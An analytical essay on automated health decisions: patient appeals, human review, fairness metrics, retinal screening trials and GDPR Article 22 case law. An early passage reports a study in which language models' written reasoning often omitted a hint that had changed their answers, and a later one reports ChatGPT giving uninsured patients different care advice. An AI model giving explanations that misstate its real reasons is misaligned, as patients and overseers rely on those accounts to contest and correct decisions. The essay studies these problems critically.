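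Distinguishing facts from choices settles part of the dispute. A diagnosis is a claim of fact, so a patient can challenge it with new evidence or an independent test without knowing how the model reached it. An allocation is a choice, and its fairness depends partly on the reasons for it. If the nursing service doesn't know why its software put one patient above another, it can't show that the reasons were relevant, however accurate the software's predictions are. The service could still use an opaque model to predict each patient's risk of hospital admission, and then apply a published rule to the predictions. The opaque part would then be a factual prediction, which the service can check against what happens.

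A language model could write every patient a fluent explanation, but the explanation might not give the actual reasons for the decision. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions and looking at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old and the questions were not about patients, so the rates may be different for a clinic's system, but the clinic can't assume that system's explanations are faithful without testing them.

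Heat maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, can also mislead. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random values and found that some heat-map methods still produced similar maps, so those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned.

A clinic could test the software's explanations by changing facts in the patient's record. Suppose the reason given for a "no referral" decision is that the mole has not grown. Testers could take 100 such cases, change the record to show growth and measure how far the risk score moves. If it barely changes, growth was not an important reason for the decision. They could then change a fact the explanation leaves out, such as the patient's postcode. If the score moves, the explanation has omitted a real reason.

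Doctors, like AI systems, sometimes give reasons that don't match how they reached a conclusion. But a patient can question her doctor further, and colleagues can hold the doctor to those reasons. A false explanation can be worse than none when a patient appeals, because she may use her only appeal to dispute a factor that didn't affect the decision.

### An appeal against "no referral"

Suppose a nurse photographs a mole on the calf of a 61-year-old man with dark skin. The software classifies it as benign and closes the case without a dermatologist seeing it. He gets a text message reading "no referral needed", with a link to an appeal form that he must return within 14 days. If he does, a clerk runs the same photographs through the same software, so the appeal cannot change the result.

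A better notice would tell him that software made the decision and no clinician looked at the photographs. It would explain that the decision was made because the mole looks harmless, not because appointments were short. It would give the main reasons for that judgement, the share of melanomas the software misses, and the number of people with skin like his in the tests. It would also list changes that should make him get in touch, such as growth or bleeding, and give a telephone number that a person answers.

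Three weeks later the patient finds blood on his sock. The original 14-day deadline would bar his appeal, but a cancer can keep growing after that, so the clinic has no good reason to refuse a diagnostic appeal based on new symptoms. An appeal against a ranking does need a closing date, because the service has to fill its places. In his case, the clinic's deadline for responding matters more. The clinic might promise a review within five working days and refer him automatically if it misses that deadline, so that he doesn't bear the risk of its delay.

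The patient telephones and describes the bleeding, which the photographs could not have shown. The clinic sends him his file, including the photographs and the software's score, which was just below the threshold for referral. A dermatologist then reviews the photographs and his account before she sees the software's answer, so it is less likely to sway her. She can book an appointment herself, and her pay doesn't depend on keeping referrals down. She notices that one photograph is blurred at the edge of the mole and refers him.

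The biopsy shows that the mole is harmless. The software classified it correctly, but the decision to refer the patient was also correct, because a careful doctor would not have ignored the bleeding. The clinic writes to him with the result and the reasons for the review decision. Because of his appeal, it also searches for other blurred photographs from the same camera and asks those patients to come back, which may help people who never appealed.

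If the clinic had instead refused him because others were more urgent, he would have needed information such as the ranking rule, his position and the cut-off. A dermatologist could correct the facts that went into his score. But if the patient objected that the rule gave too little weight to people who live far from a hospital, rereading his photographs would not address his objection. The reviewer would need the authority to make an exception or send the rule back to the people who set it.

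This kind of appeal can be manageable for a clinic. If it makes 10,000 "no referral" decisions a year and 3 per cent of patients appeal, a dermatologist who spends 15 minutes on each appeal will need 75 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 cases at three minutes each would take 500 hours. But most people with an undetected melanoma have no reason to appeal, so the clinic would still need to check a random sample of uncontested cases.

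### Whether the reviewer must be human

Another AI system, rather than a person, could read the photographs a second time if tests showed that it caught many of the first system's errors. Software could also ask about bleeding and growth. A patient who still disagrees should be able to reach a clinician, since the objection may be one that neither system's designers expected.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, show why another opinion can't always settle a dispute between a doctor and an AI. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gut bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding. The evidence on such small clots is mixed. The AI and the doctor may both be partly right, so always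 deferring to the AI, always overruling it or automatically asking a second doctor would be too crude.

A second AI could improve the estimate of the bleeding risk in that case, but the patient must also decide how much risk to accept. He needs someone who can discuss that decision with him and answer for the treatment afterwards. Pozzi and colleagues connect accountability with being able to reconstruct for the patient why the treatment was chosen.

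The case for a human reviewer is strongest when a patient challenges an allocation rule. Another AI can check whether the nursing programme applied its 40 per cent weight for illness correctly, and could calculate who would gain and lose if the weight were 50 per cent. But the people who chose the weight owe the patient a justification for it, and someone with authority over the programme must be able to change it.

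## Justice: who gains and who is harmed

In biomedical ethics, justice requires distributing health care fairly, including its benefits, costs and risks. It is one of the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. *Ethical challenges and evolving strategies in the integration of artificial intelligence* (Weiner, Dankwa-Mullan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes distributive justice, the fair allocation of resources, from procedural justice.

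A service can have fair procedures without fair outcomes, or the reverse. For example, a clinic could give every patient notice, reasons and an appeal while its software missed twice as many cancers in one group as in another.

### Relevant reasons with unequal effects

In Daniels and Sabin's account of a fair process, decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Heinrichs objects that this condition covers only the reasons for a decision, not how its results affect different groups. Software that never receives a patient's race or sex can still treat people much as if it did, because other facts act as proxies. A postcode can stand in for race, for example, and a type of insurance for income.

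He illustrates the problem with kidney transplants in the United States, a case that Beauchamp and Childress discussed in early editions of their book. The original policy aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by how healthy they are) from each donated kidney. A kidney tends to last longer if the recipient's tissue closely matches the donor's. Tissue types differ between populations, and most donors were white, so white patients were more likely to match. People of colour received fewer transplants, although the policy did not mention race and everyone could accept its reasons.

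After a policy reform gave less weight to tissue matching, more kidneys went to people of colour. The reform also reduced the total health benefit, as an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a service has 100 kidneys, and each gives 10 healthy years to a well-matched patient or 9 to a less well-matched one. If every kidney goes to a well-matched patient, the total is 1,000 years. If 20 go to less well-matched patients, the total is 980. Long survival and equal access are both relevant reasons, so the relevance condition can't determine whether the fairer distribution justifies losing 20 years.

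Defenders of Daniels and Sabin could reply that their process already lets people revise a policy when new evidence appears, but none of its four conditions explicitly requires anyone to look for that evidence. Heinrichs would therefore amend their approach, rather than abandon it, by adding a duty to measure how a proposed rule would affect different groups before adopting it.

He suggests using AI as a "measuring tape" for this purpose. One of his examples is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. The score depends on how many prescribers a patient has, how far she travels and how she pays, so a woman who lives far from a hospital and sees four specialists can be rated high-risk. Doctors who use the score to guide prescribing may deny her pain relief. But the same data could show a health service which patients have to travel furthest for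 their medicines.

Researchers can also measure how hard it is for people to reverse a decision. Heinrichs describes work by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, who consider an algorithm fair to groups if its decisions are equally hard for each group to reverse. For example, if a clinic will reconsider a refusal after a new blood test, getting the test may take one patient an hour and cost another a day's pay.

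Heinrichs accepts that measuring an effect does not show whether it is unjust, which remains a moral question. He also accepts that the people who decide what to measure may have left out the groups most affected, so he wants those groups to help design the measurements.

### An algorithm that mistook cost for need

The best-known measurement of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), examined commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

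The software gave each patient a risk score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and the hospital asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Doctors got no prompt about patients below the 55th percentile, so the software's output took effect for those patients without a clinician approving it.

The software did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

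The cause was that the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so a developer who tested only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

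Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software automatically identified. In a simulation, the researchers raised this share to 46.5 per cent by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. Many accounts say that correcting the bias would raise the share to 46.5 per cent, but no working algorithm produced that result.

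They also trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

Predicting illness instead of cost made the algorithm less useful for controlling spending. Patients in the highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs when the algorithm predicted cost, but 12.1 per cent when it predicted illness. An insurer might prefer the first algorithm and a doctor the second. By choosing the target, the developer had partly decided what the programme was for before any patient got a score.

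### Audits of newer models

Recent audits still find unequal errors, though the disadvantaged group varies. *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) reports an audit of a Jordanian model that predicts cardiovascular risk. With the same threshold for everyone, the model missed 24 per cent of women with the outcome it was meant to predict, compared with 10 per cent of men (sensitivity of 76 and 90 per cent). But it wrongly flagged 51 per cent of men without the outcome, compared with 20 per cent of women (specificity of 49 and 80 per cent).

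Women therefore face a higher risk of missed disease, and men a higher risk of unnecessary worry and treatment. The researchers suggest a separate threshold for each sex. They could not check for differences by ethnicity or income because the medical records contained neither.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) found that a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients performed worst for those aged 80 or over, the age group with the highest death rate (17.1 per cent). If one patient died and another survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 90 per cent of the time overall, but only 85 per cent of the time among patients aged 80 or over.

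An audit that finds no difference is harder to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026) gives three possible explanations: there is no difference, the auditors tested the wrong features, or the group was too small for a difference to show. The reported result can look the same in all three cases, so a hospital that publishes such an audit should also publish how many patients were in each group and how large a difference the audit could have detected.

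### Why fairness measures conflict

Auditors can compare groups in several ways, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* applies four of them to Black and white patients. Statistical parity means the software flags the same share of each group. Equalised odds means sensitivity and the false alarm rate are the same in each group. Predictive parity means a positive result is equally likely to be right in each group. Calibration means that in each group, about 20 per cent of people with a predicted risk of, say, 20 per cent go on to have the predicted outcome.

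A test usually can't satisfy all of these criteria, though each sounds fair. Suppose a clinic uses a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on 1,000 people in each of two groups. The disease affects 20 per cent of group A and 5 per cent of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 45 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
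| Chance that a positive result is right | 69% | 32% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 2.7% | 0.6% |

The test satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same in both groups. It fails predictive parity because a positive result is right 69 per cent of the time in group A and 32 per cent in group B. Negative results, however, are less reliable in group A. The test also fails statistical parity because it flags 26 per cent of group A and 14 per cent of group B.

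If p is the share of a group with the disease, s the sensitivity and f the share of healthy people who get a false alarm, the chance that a positive result is right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

Even if s and f are the same in both groups, the result depends on p. Healthy people greatly outnumber sick people in group B, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct alarms. Equalised odds and predictive parity can therefore both hold only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the test never gives a false alarm. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved one for yes-or-no predictions in 2017.

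The clinic could make positive results equally reliable by requiring stronger evidence of disease in group B. With a higher threshold, the test might find 30 of that group's 50 cases and give 13 false alarms, so a positive result would be right about 70 per cent of the time. But it would miss 20 cases instead of 5.

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Heinrichs recounts that its scores were equally accurate for different ethnic groups, but among those who did not reoffend, people of colour were twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Large differences in prevalence are also common in medicine. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, hospitals admitted 56 per cent of emergency patients aged 65 or over and 31 per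 cent of younger ones.

Which measure matters most depends on what each error does to the patient. In retinal screening, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment, but a missed case can lead to blindness, so equal sensitivity across groups should usually come first. If a positive result leads straight to a risky treatment, its reliability matters more. Calibration is especially important for decisions about heart surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) warns that a model that overestimates risk in one group will steer patients in that group away from operations that would help them.

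Developers can calculate these trade-offs, but they shouldn't choose between them alone. Heinrichs discusses the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's proposal to make this choice through a public process modelled on Daniels and Sabin's. Wong wants the organisers to explain in plain language whom each measure would help or harm, since people can't otherwise tell how an algorithm will affect them. In the example, patients from both groups would need to know that the higher threshold spares 82 people a false alarm and misses 15 more cases.

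Whoever makes the choice also has to check the result, because fixes for unfairness can fail. *RISED* (2026) cites evidence that corrections often stop working in new settings, and that penalising unfairness during training can make a model less accurate within groups. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026), researchers applied the same adjustment to everyone's predicted risk to make the predictions more accurate overall, but this widened the differences in calibration between groups. A service can also achieve equality without helping anyone, by making its test worse for the group it served better.

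### Access to retinal screening

Autonomous systems may also reduce injustice by reaching people who currently get no test. The strongest evidence comes from retinal screening.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial called ACCESS, which enrolled 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. Of these, 35 per cent were Black and 47 per cent had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Half had an autonomous AI examination during a diabetes appointment. The others got a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22 per cent) in the referral group.

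The trial shows that testing people on the spot works far better than sending them elsewhere. It does not show that the test has to be autonomous, because a clinic could take the same photographs and send them to a human reader. Wolf and colleagues considered that comparison but instead compared the test with the standard of care, referral to a specialist.

They also report that 64 per cent of the AI group followed through with a specialist, compared with 22 per cent of the referral group. The first figure covers 25 people who had just learned that they might have eye disease, 16 of whom saw a specialist, while the second covers everyone in the referral group. None of the 18 people in that group who went turned out to have the disease.

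About 15 of the 25 positive results were probably false alarms, based on a review of the images by a retina specialist, who put the software's sensitivity at 100 per cent and its specificity at 78.9 per cent. An unnecessary appointment can be a burden for a family without a car or paid leave. The nine people who did not see a specialist were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, though with so few people this could be chance.

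A trial in Rwanda comes closer to testing the effect of an immediate result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that researchers photographed the eyes of 827 people with diabetes and randomised the 275 who needed referral. Some got the AI's result immediately, and 51.5 per cent of them attended the referral appointment. The others waited for a human to grade the images, and 39.6 per cent of them attended. An immediate result seems to increase attendance, but almost half of those who got one still did not attend.

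*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) examines the routine care of more than 17,000 adults at Johns Hopkins Medicine in the United States, where some primary care clinics introduced the retinal software between 2019 and 2021. The share of patients tested each year rose by 7.6 percentage points more at those clinics than at the others, after adjustment for differences between their patients.

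The gains were larger in some disadvantaged groups. At clinics with the software, testing rose by 12.2 points among Black patients and 13.7 points among patients with Medicaid, while at the other clinics it fell by 0.6 and 4.9 points. The gap between Asian and Black patients at the AI clinics shrank from 15.6 to 3.5 points. Testing rose by only 2.8 points among patients who preferred a language other than English, an estimate too uncertain to show whether they benefited.

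The study was observational, so something else about the clinics may explain part of the difference, especially as they were recovering from the pandemic. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how many patients with positive results then saw a specialist. Michael Abràmoff, a director of the company that makes the software, co-authored both this study and the ACCESS trial. There is good evidence that autonomous screening gets more people tested, but none yet that it saves more people's sight.

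### A gain or a second-class service

At Johns Hopkins, the clinics that adopted the software served poorer patients than the clinics that didn't. Their patients' average household income in 2019 was about $63,000, compared with $90,000 at the other clinics. If this pattern spreads, poorer patients could get AI while richer ones see clinicians.

However, poorer patients may not have had access to a clinician in the first place, and many would get no eye test without the AI. *Social Determinants of Health and Impact on Screening, Prevalence, and Management* reports that Medicaid patients have more trouble getting eye appointments than privately insured patients, and that only 20 per cent of federally funded community health centres have an eye care professional on site.

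Poorer patients could also be harmed by not having access to AI, while richer patients might eventually get both the AI and a clinician. Weiner and colleagues worry that only some hospitals will be able to afford life-saving AI. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version of the retinal software for a cheaper handheld camera. In a trial with 626 people, this version met its accuracy goals, and the researchers found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex.

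To tell a gain from a second-class service, a health system has to compare the care patients get now with both the care they had before and the care better-off patients get. Suppose 30 per cent of patients in a poor district had an eye examination each year before the software was introduced, and 75 per cent do now. In a rich district, 80 per cent see a specialist. The poor district has gained a great deal and almost caught up on testing. But if 40 per cent of its patients with disease get treatment, compared with 80 per cent in the rich district, most of the injustice remains. Sullivan also wants trials to compare groups on time to care and the burden on patients.

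The health system should also check whether the software works as well for the patients it is supposed to help as it does for others. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) describes asthma models whose error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for better-off children, partly because relevant records were missing for 41 per cent of poorer children and 24 per cent of the others. Such gaps are not inevitable, since the same review includes a model of patients' social needs that showed no meaningful differences by race or ethnicity. Where gaps do exist, the software may be least reliable for people who already have trouble getting care.

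Software can also create tiers by giving different advice to different patients. Weiner and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT told insured patients to seek emergency care but sent some uninsured patients with the same symptoms to community clinics. Newer models may behave differently, but a hospital can run the same test on its own system by changing only the patient's insurance.

Staffing and patients' choices are further evidence. The software has added to the district's care if ophthalmologists use the time they save to treat more people, but it has replaced a service with a cheaper one if the district cuts their posts and patients with new symptoms can no longer see anyone. It would also be reassuring if better-off patients who could easily see a specialist chose the software. In the ACCESS trial, whose participants had a wide range of incomes, 85 per cent of those who had the AI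 examination said they would be likely to choose it again, and 57 per cent said the same of an examination by a specialist.

### Human review and harm to groups

In a viewpoint in the *Lancet* in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that having a clinician review AI output, a common answer to worries about bias, protects patients poorly against injustice. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, gives their three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale; a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once; and clinicians lack the time and freedom to question the output properly.

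The study by Obermeyer and colleagues supports the argument, because the hospital's doctors corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. They received information about patients whose scores were above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent.

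Even a careful doctor reviewing cases one by one would find it hard to notice that software misses more cancers in one group than in another. Suppose it misses 20 per cent of cancers in one group and 10 per cent in another. A doctor who sees ten patients with cancer from each group in a year can expect two misses in the first and one in the second, which looks like chance. A health system with 1,000 such patients in each group can expect 200 misses in the first and 100 in the second, and the difference is obvious.

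Combined disadvantages are harder still to detect. Suppose software catches 90 per cent of disease in Black men and white women, but 70 per cent in Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, an audit by sex finds 80 per cent for both men and women, and an audit by race finds 80 per cent for both Black and white patients. Only an audit that compares all four groups finds the gap. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in emergency triage for bias by sex and race together.

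Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue that human review makes individuals responsible for harm that institutions produce. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who helps sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if no single person is to blame for a particular harm. If a hospital buys software that underestimates Black patients' needs, its managers, the developer and the insurer all contribute to the harm, but a rule that a doctor must check each score directs attention to the doctor.

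*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) describes the dilemma a doctor faces when she disagrees with an AI tool. An endocrinologist judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but the tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision, and the patient will suffer if the AI was right. The doctor carries this burden although she did not design or choose the tool.

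Removing the reviewer would end the pretence that she can prevent group harm and free time that the hospital could spend on audits. It might help most in countries where clinicians have very large caseloads. Abulibdeh and colleagues think oversight that relies on constant human availability is unrealistic there and may add risk. But removing her would not by itself make the institution responsible, as Utah's rules on named prescribers show. Patients would also lose someone who might notice and report that several of her sickest patients had surprisingly low scores.

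Whether removing the reviewer helps therefore depends on what the hospital puts in their place. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three remedies. One treats AI as a single voice in a clinical discussion, so it needs a clinician. The other two could work for autonomous systems. One gives the affected communities oversight, with the authority to suspend harmful software. The other moves liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the software.

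Community oversight could also address Heinrichs's concern that the wrong people decide what to measure. The community members would need results for each group, people who can analyse them and the power to stop the software. If a hospital removes the reviewer and gives no one these means, it removes a weak safeguard against bias without replacing it.

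## Data protection law on solely automated health decisions

A stricter part of data protection law applies when a European hospital takes the clinician out of a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The processing need not involve AI, so the article also covers a clinic's simple rule that automatically cancels repeat prescriptions after a year without a blood test.

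Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. A clinic therefore cannot make such decisions just because no patient has objected, and needs one of three exceptions to apply: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

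### A credit score that was itself a decision

A lender refused a German woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

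The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

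As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out, the ruling extended Article 22 to service providers that only generate a score. By analogy, the supplier of a diagnostic AI could be making the decision even though a clinic acts on the AI's output. The Court's broad reading of "decision" should also apply in medicine, since Article 22 covers every sector and a wrong all-clear can do more harm than a refused loan.

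The argument about the gap applies less well to clinical AI. SCHUFA was itself responsible for the data it used, but many AI suppliers process images on a clinic's instructions, so the clinic is responsible for the decision and can require the supplier by contract to provide the information. The gap would reappear if a clinic bought results from an outside reading service that kept its method secret.

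Doctors also draw strongly on automated results that few people would call decisions. A laboratory analyser measures potassium without human judgement, and doctors send most patients with a very high reading straight to hospital. If strong reliance were enough to make a result a decision, Article 22 would restrict ordinary blood tests, which the Court is unlikely to have intended. The analyser may differ because it measures a single quantity for a clinician to interpret, whereas SCHUFA's score and a retinal AI's result both evaluate the person. But this distinction is not sharp, because laboratories also label results "normal".

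A commentary on Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. A high rate of agreement between doctor and software can't settle this, because an ophthalmologist may agree with an accurate system in 97 cases out of 100 whether they examine every image carefully or none at all. The difference would appear when the software was wrong, so a clinic could plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are examining the images.

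### Diagnosis, referral, renewal and triage

A refused renewal or referral is clearly a decision, much like the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which the GDPR's recitals give as an example. A diagnosis is a finding of fact, but after *SCHUFA* it can count as a decision if what happens next depends mostly on it. If software labels a mole benign and the clinic closes the case, the diagnosis is also the decision, but if the software labels the mole suspicious and a dermatologist then examines it, the dermatologist decides what to do. A triage rank is a decision if staff work down the list in order, and less clearly so if a nurse looks at the patients and reorders them.

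The main guidance on the second condition comes from the Article 29 Working Party, a former group of EU data protection regulators. Under its 2018 guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who can reverse a refused renewal but sees only the word "refused" does not meet that standard.

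Human involvement can also vary from one patient to the next. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale (2021) describe services that have adequate human input in general but automate the decision for some people. Retinal screening works like this when specialists see only the positive results. Article 22 protects individuals, so a specialist's review of other patients' results doesn't help a patient whose own result nobody read. For the same reason, reviewing a random 10 per cent of negative results leaves the decisions on the other 90 per cent solely automated.

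The third condition depends on how the decision affects the patient. The Working Party's guidelines list decisions that affect access to health services among those that can be significant. Refusing to renew a blood thinner would qualify, as would a triage rank that delays treatment of a brain haemorrhage. A rank that adds ten minutes to the wait for a routine scan would not, and refusing to renew a vitamin tablet probably would not. If national law entitles patients to a treatment and software classifies a patient as ineligible, the decision has a legal effect, and she need not show that it harmed her.

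Binns and Veale also ask whether a decision must actually have a significant effect or only be capable of one. If only actual effects counted, the clinic would not know which all-clears were covered until the missed cases came to light, because a correct all-clear changes little for a woman with healthy eyes. It makes more sense to ask what that kind of decision can do to a patient. Favourable decisions can count too, because Article 22 does not require the effect to be adverse. For example, approving lisinopril for a woman who takes potassium could affect her more than refusing it.

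### Why the usual basis for treatment is not enough

The exceptions are narrower for decisions based on health data, which include almost all clinical decisions. Under Article 22(4), the clinic needs either the patient's explicit consent or an EU or national law that serves a substantial public interest. Such a law must be proportionate to its aim and protect patients' rights with specific measures. The clinic needs suitable safeguards in either case. A contract with the patient is not enough, so a telehealth company that cannot provide the service it sold without automating renewals still has to meet one of these two conditions.

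When hospitals use a patient's record to treat her, they usually rely on Article 9(2)(h) rather than on her consent under data protection law. The article permits the use of health data for diagnosis, care and the management of health services, subject to a duty of professional secrecy. A hospital can therefore store a retinal photograph, send it to a specialist and run it through software that advises a doctor.

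Article 22(4) of the GDPR refers to only two of the grounds in Article 9(2), explicit consent under (a) and substantial public interest under (g). It leaves out (h), which covers processing for health care under a duty of professional secrecy. That duty keeps a patient's diagnosis confidential but doesn't protect her from a wrong diagnosis. Because (h) is left out, a hospital may be entitled to process all the data the software uses but not to let the software decide.

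Article 22(4) also leaves out the ground for protecting the vital interests of someone who can't consent. To have software rank unconscious patients without a clinician's involvement, an emergency department would need a law that allowed it.

*SCHUFA* indicates some of what such a law must require: sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a right for the person to get human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. A parliament could authorise autonomous retinal screening on these terms, and preventing blindness where ophthalmologists are scarce is a plausible public interest. Germany already has a narrower law of this kind, which lets insurers use health data to automate some decisions about paying for treatment.

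A CE mark is a poor substitute for such a law. Even if the mark covers using the AI without a doctor, it gives patients no right to challenge the result, and it probably does not authorise a particular hospital to make automated decisions about them.

### One retinal result in three versions

Suppose a clinic in an EU country photographs the eyes of a woman with diabetes, and its software returns "no referral". The clinic has not asked for her explicit consent, and no law authorises automated screening.

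In the first version, the clinic's computer files the result and nobody reads it. This breaches Article 22. The result closes the patient's case until next year's screening, and if it is wrong she could lose sight in the meantime. A technician took the photographs and a manager chose the software, but neither took part in the decision about her.

In the second version, a nurse receives the result and forwards it unchanged. She has no training in reading retinas and no authority to refer anyone against the software's advice. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. If no result reaches a patient until the nurse forwards it, she is in the loop, but only as a formality.

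Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, "solely" means that any human step is enough. The Working Party rejects that reading in its guidelines because it would let an organisation escape the article by adding a person who changes nothing. Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's staff were sufficiently involved when the company deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud. A district court accepted in 2021 that they were, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that their role had been little more than symbolic.

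*SCHUFA* also supports this conclusion. If the clinic draws strongly on the software's result, that result may itself be the decision, whatever the nurse does afterwards. The clinic could reply that the Court ruled on a chain of separate organisations, whereas here the clinic both runs the software and employs the nurse. Even without *SCHUFA*, the second version should count as solely automated, because the nurse could not have changed the result.

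England's diabetic eye screening programme uses trained graders who do not have to be doctors. Whatever her job title, the nurse's involvement would be meaningful if she had that training, looked at the photographs and could refer the patient herself.

In the third version, an ophthalmologist opens the image, checks the patient's history and agrees with the software. Provided she was able and willing to disagree, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22 does not prohibit it and the clinic can rely on its usual basis for providing care.

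Her position would weaken if the clinic gave her 500 images an hour, or about seven seconds each. She would still have the competence and authority to change a result, but hardly any time to consider the data. No court has set a minimum review time. A regulator could ask about her workload, how often she overrides the software and whether she catches planted errors. If she approves results without reading them, the third version is the same as the second, except that a better-qualified person has replaced the nurse.

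### What the clinic must explain

A clinic that makes solely automated decisions must tell patients so when it collects their data, and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Patients can also ask for this information later under Article 15. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains how much information they can expect.

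A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court found that the agency had explained too little, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough.

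A Vienna court then appointed an expert to determine what CK needed. The expert said this included the data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The explanation had to help her contest the decision, and the agency could not refuse to give one on the ground that its calculations were complex.

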